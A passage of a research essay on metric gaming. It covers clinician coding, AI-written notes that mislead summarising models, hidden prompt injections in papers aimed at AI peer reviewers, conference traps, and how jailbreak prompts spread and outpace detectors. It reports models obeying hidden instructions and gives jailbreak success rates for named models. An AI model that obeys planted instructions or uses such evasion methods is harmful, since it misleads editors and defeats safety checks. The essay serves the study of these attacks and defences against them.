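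Physicians can apply to leave Cigna's downcoding programme after appealing five decisions, and they qualify if at least 80% of the reviewed claims were correct, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Cigna Clarifies Terms, Conditions of Its High-Level E/M Downcoding Policy*. An exempt physician could therefore have overbilled on up to one in five of those claims, although Cigna plans to check again periodically.

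The policy is weak as a response to AI mainly because it targets outliers. The American College of Radiology's *CMS NCD Updates and Coding Revisions* describes the targets as providers who bill higher levels for routine services than their peers do. If AI scribes raise everyone's codes by a similar amount, nobody stands out more than before, so the policy can restrain a few aggressive users while the average billing level keeps rising.

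### Changing the code instead of the prescription

A study of antibiotic prescribing shows that clinicians can adapt their codes to a performance measure even when no payment depends directly on those codes. *Mixed-method evaluation of interactive provider dashboards for comparison of outpatient antibiotic prescribing* (Percival, Dukes and colleagues, 2026) covers 445,349 visits to seven walk-in clinics in Iowa between 2018 and 2023. From November 2021, the clinics sent staff regular reports on how often they prescribed antibiotics for conditions that never need them, such as bronchitis, and how they compared with their colleagues. Supervisors discussed the results in staff reviews.

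The measure was a fixed rule based on diagnosis codes. It left out any visit with at least one code for a condition that might need an antibiotic, so a clinician could remove a prescription from the count by choosing a different diagnosis.

| | Before the reports | After the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a code that counted | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| Antibiotics given at those visits | 10.2% | 8.9% |
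| Antibiotics given at all visits | 23.1% | 23.7% |

Antibiotic prescriptions that counted against staff fell from about 12 to 7 per 1,000 visits, a large improvement on the measure, but total antibiotic prescriptions rose from 231 to 237 per 1,000 visits. One physician assistant told the researchers, "I've only changed how I play the computer game."

Some clinicians also prescribed less, rather than only changing their codes. After adjusting for the pandemic, the season and the mix of patients, Percival and colleagues found that overall prescribing fell by 8% when the reports began, then rose again by about 1% a month. Some of the new codes may also have been more accurate than the old ones. The study had no control group, and the researchers interviewed only ten clinicians, so it cannot show how much of the shift in codes was gaming.

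None of these studies observed clinicians wording their notes to trigger or prevent a predictive alert, such as a warning that a patient may be developing a dangerous infection. The Iowa study comes closest, but its clinicians were changing codes to improve a performance report. Clinicians might still adapt their wording to alerts, either leaving out a phrase to avoid false alarms or including it to get help quickly.

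### When other models read AI-written notes

AI-written notes can also affect other models without anyone trying to game them. Hospitals increasingly use language models to summarise patients' records, and those records now include text that other models wrote. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested how this text affects the summaries. They took 300 hospital records from before the era of language models, inserted AI-written summaries of the earlier notes, and asked a model to describe each patient's stay.

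The descriptions became slightly worse as the inserted AI summaries took up more of the record. When the summaries made up half of it, the descriptions' rated accuracy was almost half a point lower, on a scale from 1 to 5, than with the same amount of copied human text. The content of the summaries caused the decline. Length alone did not explain it, since copied text and standard filler had little effect, and neither did AI wording, since human notes rephrased by a model did no harm. The effect was small, about half as large as the variation between repeated attempts at the same description, but a measure of similarity to doctors' own descriptions fell for all seven models tested.

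In a second experiment, which is more relevant to billing, Liu and colleagues added a diagnosis that appeared nowhere in the patient's record, worded as an unconfirmed possibility. The main model repeated it in 25% of cases when the diagnosis was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16% when it was not. It almost always described the condition as possible rather than confirmed. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the change. A clinician who reviewed 24 cases judged that only 14 of the insertions were unsupported diagnoses. The model repeated 7 of those 14, and 5 of the 7 would probably have led to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

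The researchers had a language model add these diagnoses on purpose, so the rates do not measure how often scribes make such errors. But for hospital stays, American coding rules generally let hospitals code a diagnosis that is still "possible" at discharge as if the patient had it. A "possible" diagnosis that a scribe wrongly added could therefore pass through a summary into a coding tool and raise the bill, even though no clinician made it.

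## Hidden instructions to AI reviewers in scientific papers

AI-written text in a hospital record can unintentionally mislead the next model that reads it, but some scientists have deliberately added text to their papers to influence a model. Before a journal or conference accepts a paper, other researchers review it, and some of them now ask a chatbot to assess it. In July 2025, the news outlet Nikkei Asia reported that authors were hiding instructions to such chatbots in their papers.

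Nikkei found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints (papers posted publicly, often before review) from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to *Prompt Injection in Academic Papers* (Nair, 2026). A few days later, Lin found 18 such preprints, as reported in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025). The manuscripts' authors had used white letters on a white page or microscopic type, which people overlook but software can extract like any other text. Computer scientists call this prompt injection, which means placing text in material a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. It can work because language models do not reliably distinguish the document they are assessing from the instructions they are supposed to follow.

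### What the hidden text asked for

Lin sorts the 18 papers into four types. Ten contained a short demand for a positive review, three contained an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained an outline for a whole review, with strengths to praise and trivial faults to mention.

Many authors used identical wording, which suggests that they copied it. Techdirt's *Is Including Hidden AI Prompts In Academic Papers Gaming The Peer Review* (2025) quotes a report in *Nature* that links some of the messages to a November 2024 post on X. In that post, a researcher at NVIDIA compared ChatGPT's reviews of a paper with and without such a message. Unlike the phone users' tips in Kenya, this tip worked the same way for everyone, since an author could paste the message into any paper with almost no effort.

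The true number of papers with hidden instructions is probably higher. Lin searched five preprint sites for known phrases and found them only on arXiv. Authors can also hide text in the version they send to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) suggests that the authors who were caught had forgotten to remove it. Some deleted the text later, but arXiv keeps earlier versions.

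### The authors' explanations

One author called the practice inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules, calling it a "counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI".

Lin rejects this defence because a real trap would not benefit the person who set it. An author could have asked the model to review a different paper, which would expose the reviewer without improving the submission's chances. A demand for praise is also a poor trap, since a chatbot's favourable review can look much like a person's.

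Some authors did have a grievance. One told the Blog of the APA about a review that seemed to come from a language model. According to Philosophy News, the reviewer ignored follow-up questions and recommended rejection, although the two other reviewers leaned towards acceptance. The editors did not appoint a replacement. An author in this position may want both to retaliate and to get the paper accepted. In the first version of the article, Lin called the hidden text research misconduct that showed intent to manipulate. In the published version, Lin calls it a questionable research practice, a lesser charge that allows for the possibility that some authors copied the text naively.

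Institutions had few rules in place. One university promised guidelines on AI. Lin reports that 46% of the top 100 medical journals banned AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. Conferences began to scan submissions, and at least one rejected a paper without review because it contained hidden text, even though the conference's policies did not explicitly forbid the practice. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, classified hidden instructions as misconduct for its 2026 meeting.

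### Whether the instructions work

In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) tested three small commercial models on a mock urology paper. They wrote one sound version and three flawed ones, with the flaw in the methods, the results or the discussion, and ran each condition 30 times. Hidden text raised the share of reviews recommending acceptance from 0% to nearly 100% for all three models. The table gives the average scores out of 5.

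| Model | Without hidden text | With hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.00 | 4.99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.14 | 4.85 |

The hidden text also reduced the share of reviews that fully identified the flaw in the methods, from 56.3% to 25.6%. Asking for a strict review did not prevent the manipulation. An earlier version of the study, *Invisible Text Injection*, also tested a reviewer prompt that asked the model to reject the paper. With that prompt, the hidden text did not significantly change the scores, but it still made the models worse at finding flaws. So the effect depends partly on the reviewer's prompt, which the paper's author can't control.

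*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, in which GPT-5-mini reviewed 1,441 papers from two machine-learning conferences. A widely reported instruction demanding a positive review had a smaller effect here, raising the average rating from 6.86 to 7.21 out of 10. With a different instruction, the model gave 30% of papers a perfect 10, a score it never gave otherwise. The older GPT-4o mini gave a 10 to 57% of papers with the same instruction.

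Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025), in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, hid an instruction to reject the paper in each of 484 papers that the machine-learning conference ICML had accepted. The instruction lowered Llama 3's scores by an average of 6.2 points out of 10 when it was in English, 5.2 in Japanese and 4.2 in Chinese, but only 0.05 in Arabic. The researchers suspect that the model follows instructions less reliably in Arabic. Authors would have no reason to hide this instruction in their own papers, so the study measures how easily a model can be swayed rather than how much authors could gain.

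Authors may gain little from hidden instructions because many models already review leniently. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had ten models review 1,000 ICLR submissions. Human reviewers' ratings favoured acceptance 43% of the time. Without any hidden text, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings favoured acceptance for 94% of the papers and Mistral Medium's for 99%. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the hidden sentences found in real preprints on GPT-4o, but could not show that it helped because the reviews were already very positive.

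None of these experiments involved a real decision on a paper, which usually depends on several reviews and an editor's judgement. They show that hidden text can change what a chatbot writes, but not that it has ever got a paper accepted.

### Whether newer models resist better

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested how one hidden sentence affected twelve models' reviews of 898 conference papers. The table shows, for six of the models, how often the sentence raised a paper's score from below 8 out of 10 to at least 8.

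| Model | Released | Papers raised to 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 66% |

OpenAI's newer models resisted hidden instructions much better than its older ones, but Google's small models did not improve much, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee that a model will resist. GPT-5.4 also reviews more harshly, which makes a score of 8 harder to reach, but the hidden sentence rarely raised its scores by any amount.

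A model that resists one hidden sentence may not resist others. The sentence that Li and colleagues used closely resembles those in the 2025 news reports, so developers could have trained newer models to ignore it. GPT-5-mini barely reacted to a similar sentence in Zhu and colleagues' study. In Keuper's study, which used different wording and a different set-up, hidden text raised the share of papers the model favoured from 54% to 100%. *SafeReview* (2026) trained a reviewing model against a second model that kept generating new hidden text, and found that the attacks did more damage when the second model was larger.

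Keuper noticed that the models least affected by hidden text were also bad at following legitimate instructions. More than half the time, three of them gave ratings that were not on the review form. This fits the weak effect of Arabic text on Llama 3, and it suggests that some models appear resistant only because they follow instructions poorly. The results for GPT-5.4 show that a model can follow the review form and still ignore the hidden text.

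Warning a model about hidden instructions gives limited protection. *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* (Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 180 medical papers, first without hidden text and then with hidden text that contradicted each model's first recommendation. The recommendation changed in 84.4% of cases, and in 76.8% when the prompt included an instruction to disregard any such text. With that instruction, DeepSeek-V3 detected the hidden text in 61.1% of papers but changed its recommendation in 99.4%. Some changes may be due to chance, since the researchers did not repeat the reviews without hidden text.

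Most of that hidden text called for rejection, because the models had initially accepted most papers. Only 77 cases tested the change an author would want, from rejection to acceptance. The hidden text succeeded in 58 of these without the warning and in 31 with it. Warnings may therefore work better against authors than they did overall, though 77 cases is a small sample.

### Organisers plant their own text

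The organisers of ICML 2026 used the same weakness to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. In the papers sent to these reviewers, they hid a request to include two particular phrases in the review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers drew each paper's phrases at random from a list of 170,000. Any given pair had less than a one in ten billion chance of being drawn, so a person writing independently would almost never use both. The organisers estimated a 0.0001 probability of wrongly flagging even one review, and a person checked every match.

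They found 795 violations, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 reviewers. They also rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers, who had to review papers to have their own work considered. The true number was probably higher. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method is easy to evade and mostly catches people who paste a paper into an AI model and copy out the answer. The method was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

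This is close to the neutral trap that Lin said an honest author would have set. Even so, some scientists objected when NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, did something similar in 2026. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook forbids reviewers to share submissions with "unsanctioned LLMs". The computer scientist Sören Auer told The Transmitter (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026) that he had rejected a paper after finding the hidden text, because he thought its authors were cheating. He reversed the decision after finding similar text in a second paper, but worried that other reviewers would not realise their mistake. The organisers said they were telling reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the papers.

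Auer also argued that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust reviewing depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, said such traps blame reviewers too much and don't solve the larger problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reported "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of copied AI reviews.

The method also works only if models follow hidden instructions. Agarwal and colleagues found that most leading models followed the planted request more than 80% of the time. If developers teach models to ignore all instructions inside documents, hidden instructions will no longer help authors get favourable reviews or help organisers detect reviews written by AI.

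### How manipulation could improve peer review

Gans (2025) argues in *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* that hidden instructions could sometimes make peer review better. He uses a theoretical model of authors and reviewers. If AI reviews take little effort to obtain, reviewers may stop reading papers themselves. If those reviews are also poor, acceptance is no longer good evidence of a paper's quality, and the market for publication collapses. In the model, a moderate chance of detecting hidden text can prevent this. Only authors with weak papers then risk hiding instructions, so finding hidden text is evidence that a paper is weak, and reviewers go back to reading some of the papers.

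An example with invented numbers, separate from Gans's model, shows how this can happen. Half of all papers are strong and half are weak. Without hidden text, the AI recommends 60% of strong papers and 40% of weak ones. A referee who reads the papers recommends every strong one and 10% of the weak ones. Hidden text makes the AI recommend every paper that contains it but doesn't affect human readers. The journal catches half of the papers with hidden text and rejects them before review.

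Suppose every referee relies on the AI, and the journal catches hidden text half the time. Adding hidden text then lowers a strong paper's chance of acceptance from 60% to 50% but raises a weak paper's chance from 40% to 50%, so only weak papers would contain it.

Hidden instructions make the AI reviewer less reliable. Of 100 strong and 100 weak papers, the journal catches 50 weak ones and sends out the other 150. The AI rejects 40 strong papers and recommends all 50 weak ones, so it misjudges 60% of the 150. A referee who reads them misjudges 3%. If nobody hid text, the AI would misjudge 40% and a careful referee 5%, so having a referee read the papers would prevent fewer mistakes than it does when some contain hidden text.

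Suppose referees think reading a paper themselves is worth the effort only if it reduces their error rate by at least 50 percentage points. They read if all authors of weak papers hide text, because reading then cuts errors by 57 points, and rely on the AI if no authors hide text. But if every referee reads, hidden text brings only the risk of detection, so authors stop using it and referees go back to the AI. Neither group gains by changing its behavior when two-thirds of referees read and three-quarters of weak papers contain hidden text.

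| Hidden text caught | Who hides text | Referees who read | Strong papers accepted | Weak papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone | None | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | Three-quarters of authors of weak papers | Two-thirds | 87% | 20% |
| 70% | Nobody | None | 60% | 40% |

The result depends on referees caring enough about mistakes to start reading papers again. If they never read, 50% of weak papers get in when half of the hidden text is caught, compared with 40% when 70% is caught. People who submit weak papers hide text only when it improves their chances, so detecting some of them cannot by itself make up for those who succeed. The ICML figures give some reason to doubt that referees care enough, since hundreds of reviewers used a language model even though the trap was public and many had papers of their own at stake.

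Gans's argument also depends on researchers with strong papers not hiding text. The author whose paper two reviewers favoured may be a counterexample. If resentment of AI reviews leads good researchers to hide text too, detecting it is weaker evidence about a paper's quality. When AI reviews are good enough, Gans recommends strong rather than moderate detection, because journals can then rely on the AI without anyone manipulating it.

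### Adapting to a model that is officially not in use

A lender or a transplant network knows which rule it uses and can compare the data from before and after people adapt. Conferences that banned AI reviewing could not make this comparison, because they did not know which chatbots their reviewers used, what the reviewers asked, or how accurate the answers were on ordinary papers. Authors were adapting to a model that officially played no part in the decision, so nobody was measuring the effect. According to Nair, the hidden instructions came to light when a reporter selected all the text in a preprint and an extra line appeared.

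Yet AI use in peer review was common. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* cites an estimate that reviewers used AI assistance for at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews. Li and colleagues cite a *Nature* survey in which more than half of researchers said they used AI tools in peer review, often against the rules.

If reviewers used language models officially, conferences could measure the effects. In its *AI-Assisted Reviewing Experiment*, NeurIPS (2026) randomly assigns language model help to some reviews and logs every exchange. But both reviewers and authors must consent, so the trial can't show what happens when reviewers use a chatbot secretly or authors try to exploit one.

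Such records will matter more if authors turn to methods that need no hidden text. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an experiment in which rewriting papers, without changing their scientific content, raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. A scan for hidden text would not flag such a paper, and an editor could not easily tell whether the author had rewritten it for an AI reviewer or for human readers.

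## How jailbreak prompts spread and how fast detectors go out of date

Many authors who hid instructions in their papers seem to have copied the wording. Chatbot users also copy jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works for many forbidden requests, so thousands of people can reuse one person's prompt. Developers train separate detectors to recognise such prompts, using the jailbreaks in circulation when they collect the data, but users then move on to new ones.

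Trying to get round a refusal is common. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a week in the summer of 2024. About a quarter had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had first refused, often out of curiosity, for fun or to find information. That figure includes people who just asked again, so it is only weak evidence of how many used a shared jailbreak.

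### Who writes the prompts and who copies them

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed early record of jailbreak prompts. It covers 15,140 prompts that appeared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites or in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks.

Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once, but 28 kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine each. The most active account posted 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

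Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 clusters of similar prompts, which they call "communities". About 91% of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. These small clusters involved two accounts and lasted 42 days on average, compared with 24 accounts and 208 days for the larger ones. The researchers suggest that people share and vary a prompt once it proves effective, and that other prompts soon disappear.

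Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. One cluster that began on Discord took more than 100 days to appear anywhere else, perhaps because users there asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. A developer who watches only public websites would learn of such prompts late. Outsiders who want to warn a developer often have no way to report a jailbreak, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

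Five jailbreaks succeeded about 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though the earliest had been online for more than 240 days. Prompts from the larger clusters had an average success rate of 68.5% on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 67.1% on the June version, but only 10.3% on the November version. The November version even refused to do simple sums when the request came with an old jailbreak. This suggests that OpenAI's new safeguard detected the jailbreaks themselves, whatever the user was asking for. It was worse at detecting reworded versions, which raised the average success rate to between 27% and 39%.

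### Copying what works

In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) measured copying directly in Tensor Trust, an online game. Each player wrote instructions telling a language model to guard a virtual bank account, then tried to break into other players' accounts with prompt injections. Players could read every attack on their own account and see whether it had worked.

Chen and colleagues used 563,349 attack records from a game, dated June 2023 to February 2024. Within a week, players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks circulating at the time that they had not received. They rarely reused attacks that the game scored as failures even though the model's reply looked like a success. Most of the copying came from players who were already attacking others, so reading an attack mainly helped active attackers improve rather than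 prompting defenders to start attacking.

The records also helped players defend themselves. Owners of breached accounts who returned within a week changed their defence 78% of the time. The success rate of similar attacks against them then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other players.

The game rewarded attacks, so the 10% figure may not apply to chatbots. But if chatbot users also prefer to copy what works, a growing share of the jailbreaks a model receives will get past its current defences. Developers cannot test a detector on these jailbreaks before release if nobody has found them yet.

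The trade in jailbreaks has since become more specialised. According to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, a researcher at the threat-intelligence company Open Measures found that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram.

### A detector trained on one month of jailbreaks

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a detector goes out of date. Their benchmark contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from Shen and colleagues' collection. Piet and colleagues discarded most of that collection as unsuitable, often because a prompt worked for only one request.

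The other 3,000 jailbreaks are random draws from 76 prompts on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked. Piet and colleagues drew ten for each day. About half of the draws imitated novices, who favoured prompts with more votes, and the rest imitated experienced users, who favoured prompts that were gaining votes quickly. They then added a different harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one, so that a detector could not succeed by memorising the requests.

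A detector trained on the first month of data and left unchanged for the next nine missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% by the end, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. A developer who had promised the first miss rate would have expected 1 jailbreak in 500 to get through, but by the end about 1 in 18 did.

A detector's false positive rate has to be very low because most prompts are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts raises about 10,000 false alarms a day, or ten for every jailbreak. At 0.1%, it raises about one for every jailbreak.

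Developers often choose a detector's threshold for flagging prompts by testing it on a curated set of harmless prompts. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that real conversations can differ so much from these sets that the same threshold produces a very different false positive rate in use.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Retraining a detector on recent prompts can keep it up to date, but paying people to label the prompts is expensive. Piet and colleagues used the detector's own labels instead. Each week, the current detector labeled all the new prompts, and the researchers trained the next week's detector on everything collected so far, treating those labels as correct. Over the whole period, this reduced the share of jailbreaks missed from about 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and retraining on the true labels did no better.

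A detector can improve by training on its own judgements. Suppose prompts are arranged along a line by similarity, and a detector recognises any jailbreak within 1 unit of those it has trained on. If jailbreaks move half a unit each week, each new batch is close enough for the detector to label correctly, and training on that batch extends its range. After ten weeks the jailbreaks are 5 units from where they started, and the retrained detector still catches them, while one that was never retrained has missed them since the third week.

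Now suppose a new jailbreak appears 3 units away. The detector labels it harmless, and retraining the detector on that wrong label can make it more confident that the jailbreak is harmless.

The first detector must also be good enough to label the next batch correctly. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed when people labelled only the first month or the first week of data.

| Initial human labels | False positive rate | Never retrained | Retrained weekly on own labels | Retrained weekly on true labels |
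|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One month | 0.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | 1% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |

With one week of labels and a false positive rate of 1%, retraining made the detector slightly worse. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, weekly retraining helped but monthly retraining did not, and the detector retrained monthly missed 4.4% of jailbreaks.

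Labelling is probably harder in real use than in this benchmark, where about 1 in 6 prompts is a jailbreak and almost everything the detector flags is one. In the example of a million prompts a day, about half of the flagged prompts would be harmless even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the next detector would be trained on all of them as jailbreaks.

### Watching what a prompt does

Piet and colleagues designed a second method for detecting jailbreaks that look nothing like earlier ones. It relies on a universal jailbreak working for many requests, however it is worded. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the request that came with it. It then combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small language model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the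 monitor classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer. The retrained detector did better, and the monitor acts only after the chatbot has answered. But the monitor was much better at catching two kinds of machine-generated attack that were absent from the training data. Of the attacks that produced harmful answers, it caught 51% of one kind and 79% of the other, while the retrained detector caught 10% and 14%. Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor to find new jailbreaks, which analysts could then add to the detector's training data.

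Another option is an alarm that alerts developers when incoming prompts have changed, without classifying individual prompts as jailbreaks. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes one based on a model's internal representations of the prompts. A simpler alarm could monitor a safety classifier's scores for changes, but *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) shows how this can fail. Attacks designed to fool one classifier received the same scores from it as safe prompts, so the change was not detectable from those scores. A second classifier, which the attacks had not targeted, gave them higher scores and triggered the alarm in 14 of 40 tests. The researchers simulated the start of each attack, so the result does not show how well such alarms detect gradual change in real use.

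### Attackers who don't know about the detector

Retraining a detector on its own labels works only if the prompts drift slowly, and Piet and colleagues' benchmark may make the drift look slower than it was. Its 76 prompts from JailbreakChat appear an average of about 40 times each, so the detector had many chances to learn them. Shen and colleagues report that the website stopped updating after May 2023, so much of the later drift may come from old prompts gaining or losing popularity rather than from new ones. Piet and colleagues also treated each prompt as first appearing on the day its votes peaked, which leaves out its early spread.

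A more serious limitation is that they assumed attackers either did not know about the detector or did not try to evade it. JailbreakChat's users voted for prompts that worked on ChatGPT, and had no reason to care about a detector that researchers built later. In performative prediction terms, the data changed over time but did not depend on the detector. If a company deployed the detector, people whose jailbreaks stopped working would look for ones that it missed, and the rise from 0.2% to 5.5% could be much faster.

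Research on malware, where attackers have adapted to detectors for much longer, suggests that updating a detector to keep up with drift does not by itself make it hard to evade. *REPLICANT* (2026) tested malware detectors over three years of data and found that no earlier strategy improved both classification of new software and resistance to evasion. Updating a detector that had been hardened against evasion made it better at classifying new software but easier to fool. A new method that trained for both goals at once avoided most of this trade-off.

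### Whether there is an arms race

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, dispute the idea that attackers and defenders are in an arms race. They gathered 2.2 million chatbot conversations from six public collections and analysed a sample of about 104,000. They compared users' messages on 12 measures of complexity, such as length, vocabulary variety and how predictable the text was to a language model.

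Creo and colleagues found that jailbreak attempts were about as complex as ordinary conversations. The largest difference was in length, but a message from a successful jailbreak was longer than one from an ordinary conversation only about 60% of the time (50% would mean no difference). In the one collection that covered a long enough period to track changes, users' messages did not become more complex, while the chatbots' answers became less toxic in June 2023. Creo and colleagues conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity while safety measures improve.

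Their definition of a jailbreak weakens this conclusion. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's messages and the chatbot's answers as toxic, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user's messages were toxic. A user who swears at a chatbot can therefore count as attempting a jailbreak, while one who politely obtains dangerous technical instructions may not. Sophisticated jailbreaks may be especially likely to be missed this way. The definition also makes the fall in toxicity hard to interpret, because Shen and colleagues found that the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered forbidden questions about as often as the March version.

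Shen and colleagues found that prompts shared as jailbreaks were about 1.5 times as long as other shared prompts. The jailbreaks were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updated models. This timing looks more like adaptation than the overall difference in length does, although longer jailbreaks did not succeed significantly more often.

Detectors can go out of date even if typical jailbreaks never become more complex. A new jailbreak only has to differ from those in the training data, as the toy example with prompts on a line shows. Most users also copy their jailbreaks, so the average complexity of what they type is a poor measure of how hard it was for someone to find a prompt that worked.

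The evidence on skilled attackers does suggest an arms race. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that experts needed 40 times as long to find jailbreaks for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives what appears to be the same comparison as a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, adds that stronger safeguards push attackers towards more complex jailbreaks.

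These findings are compatible with those of Creo and colleagues if most people make casual attempts while a few experts work harder and harder. Creo and colleagues call the situation a "fragile equilibrium" because ordinary users could copy a more sophisticated jailbreak that someone else had developed. In strategic classification terms, better safeguards raise the manipulation cost for whoever finds the first working prompt, but hardly at all for those who copy it.

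### How far to trust success rates

Most claims about whether models are becoming safer rest on an attack's success rate, the share of forbidden requests for which it gets an answer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show that this rate can depend heavily on who or what judges the answers. They tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. One attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only restated the request.

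The number of attempts matters as well. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues asked one model the 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak, and it refused all of them when asked once. When they asked each request 100 times, half of the requests received at least one harmful answer according to the language model that graded the answers, or about 42% according to the researchers' informal reading. A developer who tests each request once could honestly report no failures even though users could find some by repeating the requests.

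*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that human annotators also disagree about some answers, so when an automated judge disagrees with a human one, the automated judge is not always wrong.

These problems make studies from different years hard to compare. For *PrompTrend* (2025), Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues collected 198 prompts from online communities between January and May 2025 and tried 71 variations of each on nine commercial models. Success rates ranged from 0.6% to 4.1%, far below the 68.5% that Shen and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 in March 2023. Models had probably improved, but the methods also differed. Shen and colleagues selected prompts from the most widely shared clusters, whereas Gasmi and colleagues averaged over many variations, some of which may have made a prompt less effective.

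Gasmi and colleagues also classified 45% of the outcomes as neither a clear refusal nor a clear success. If just 1 in 20 of these were successes, the overall success rate would roughly double, from 2.0% to 4.2%. The paper also reports success rates of 11% for low-risk prompts and 17% for moderate-risk ones, which cannot average to the overall 2.0%. Its finding that few variations worked well across several families of models is more useful, since it suggests that a test on one company's model is weak evidence about another's.

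### Jailbreaks for models released in 2026

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, found very large differences between the leading companies' models in a July 2026 test. The researchers combined 67 known techniques into possible jailbreaks and tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts, using requests about chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons and about cyberattacks. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked for more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas.

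| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A newer model version was not always safer. Grok 4.5 resisted the biological jailbreaks that experts had found for Grok 4.3, but in every other area it had at least about as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.

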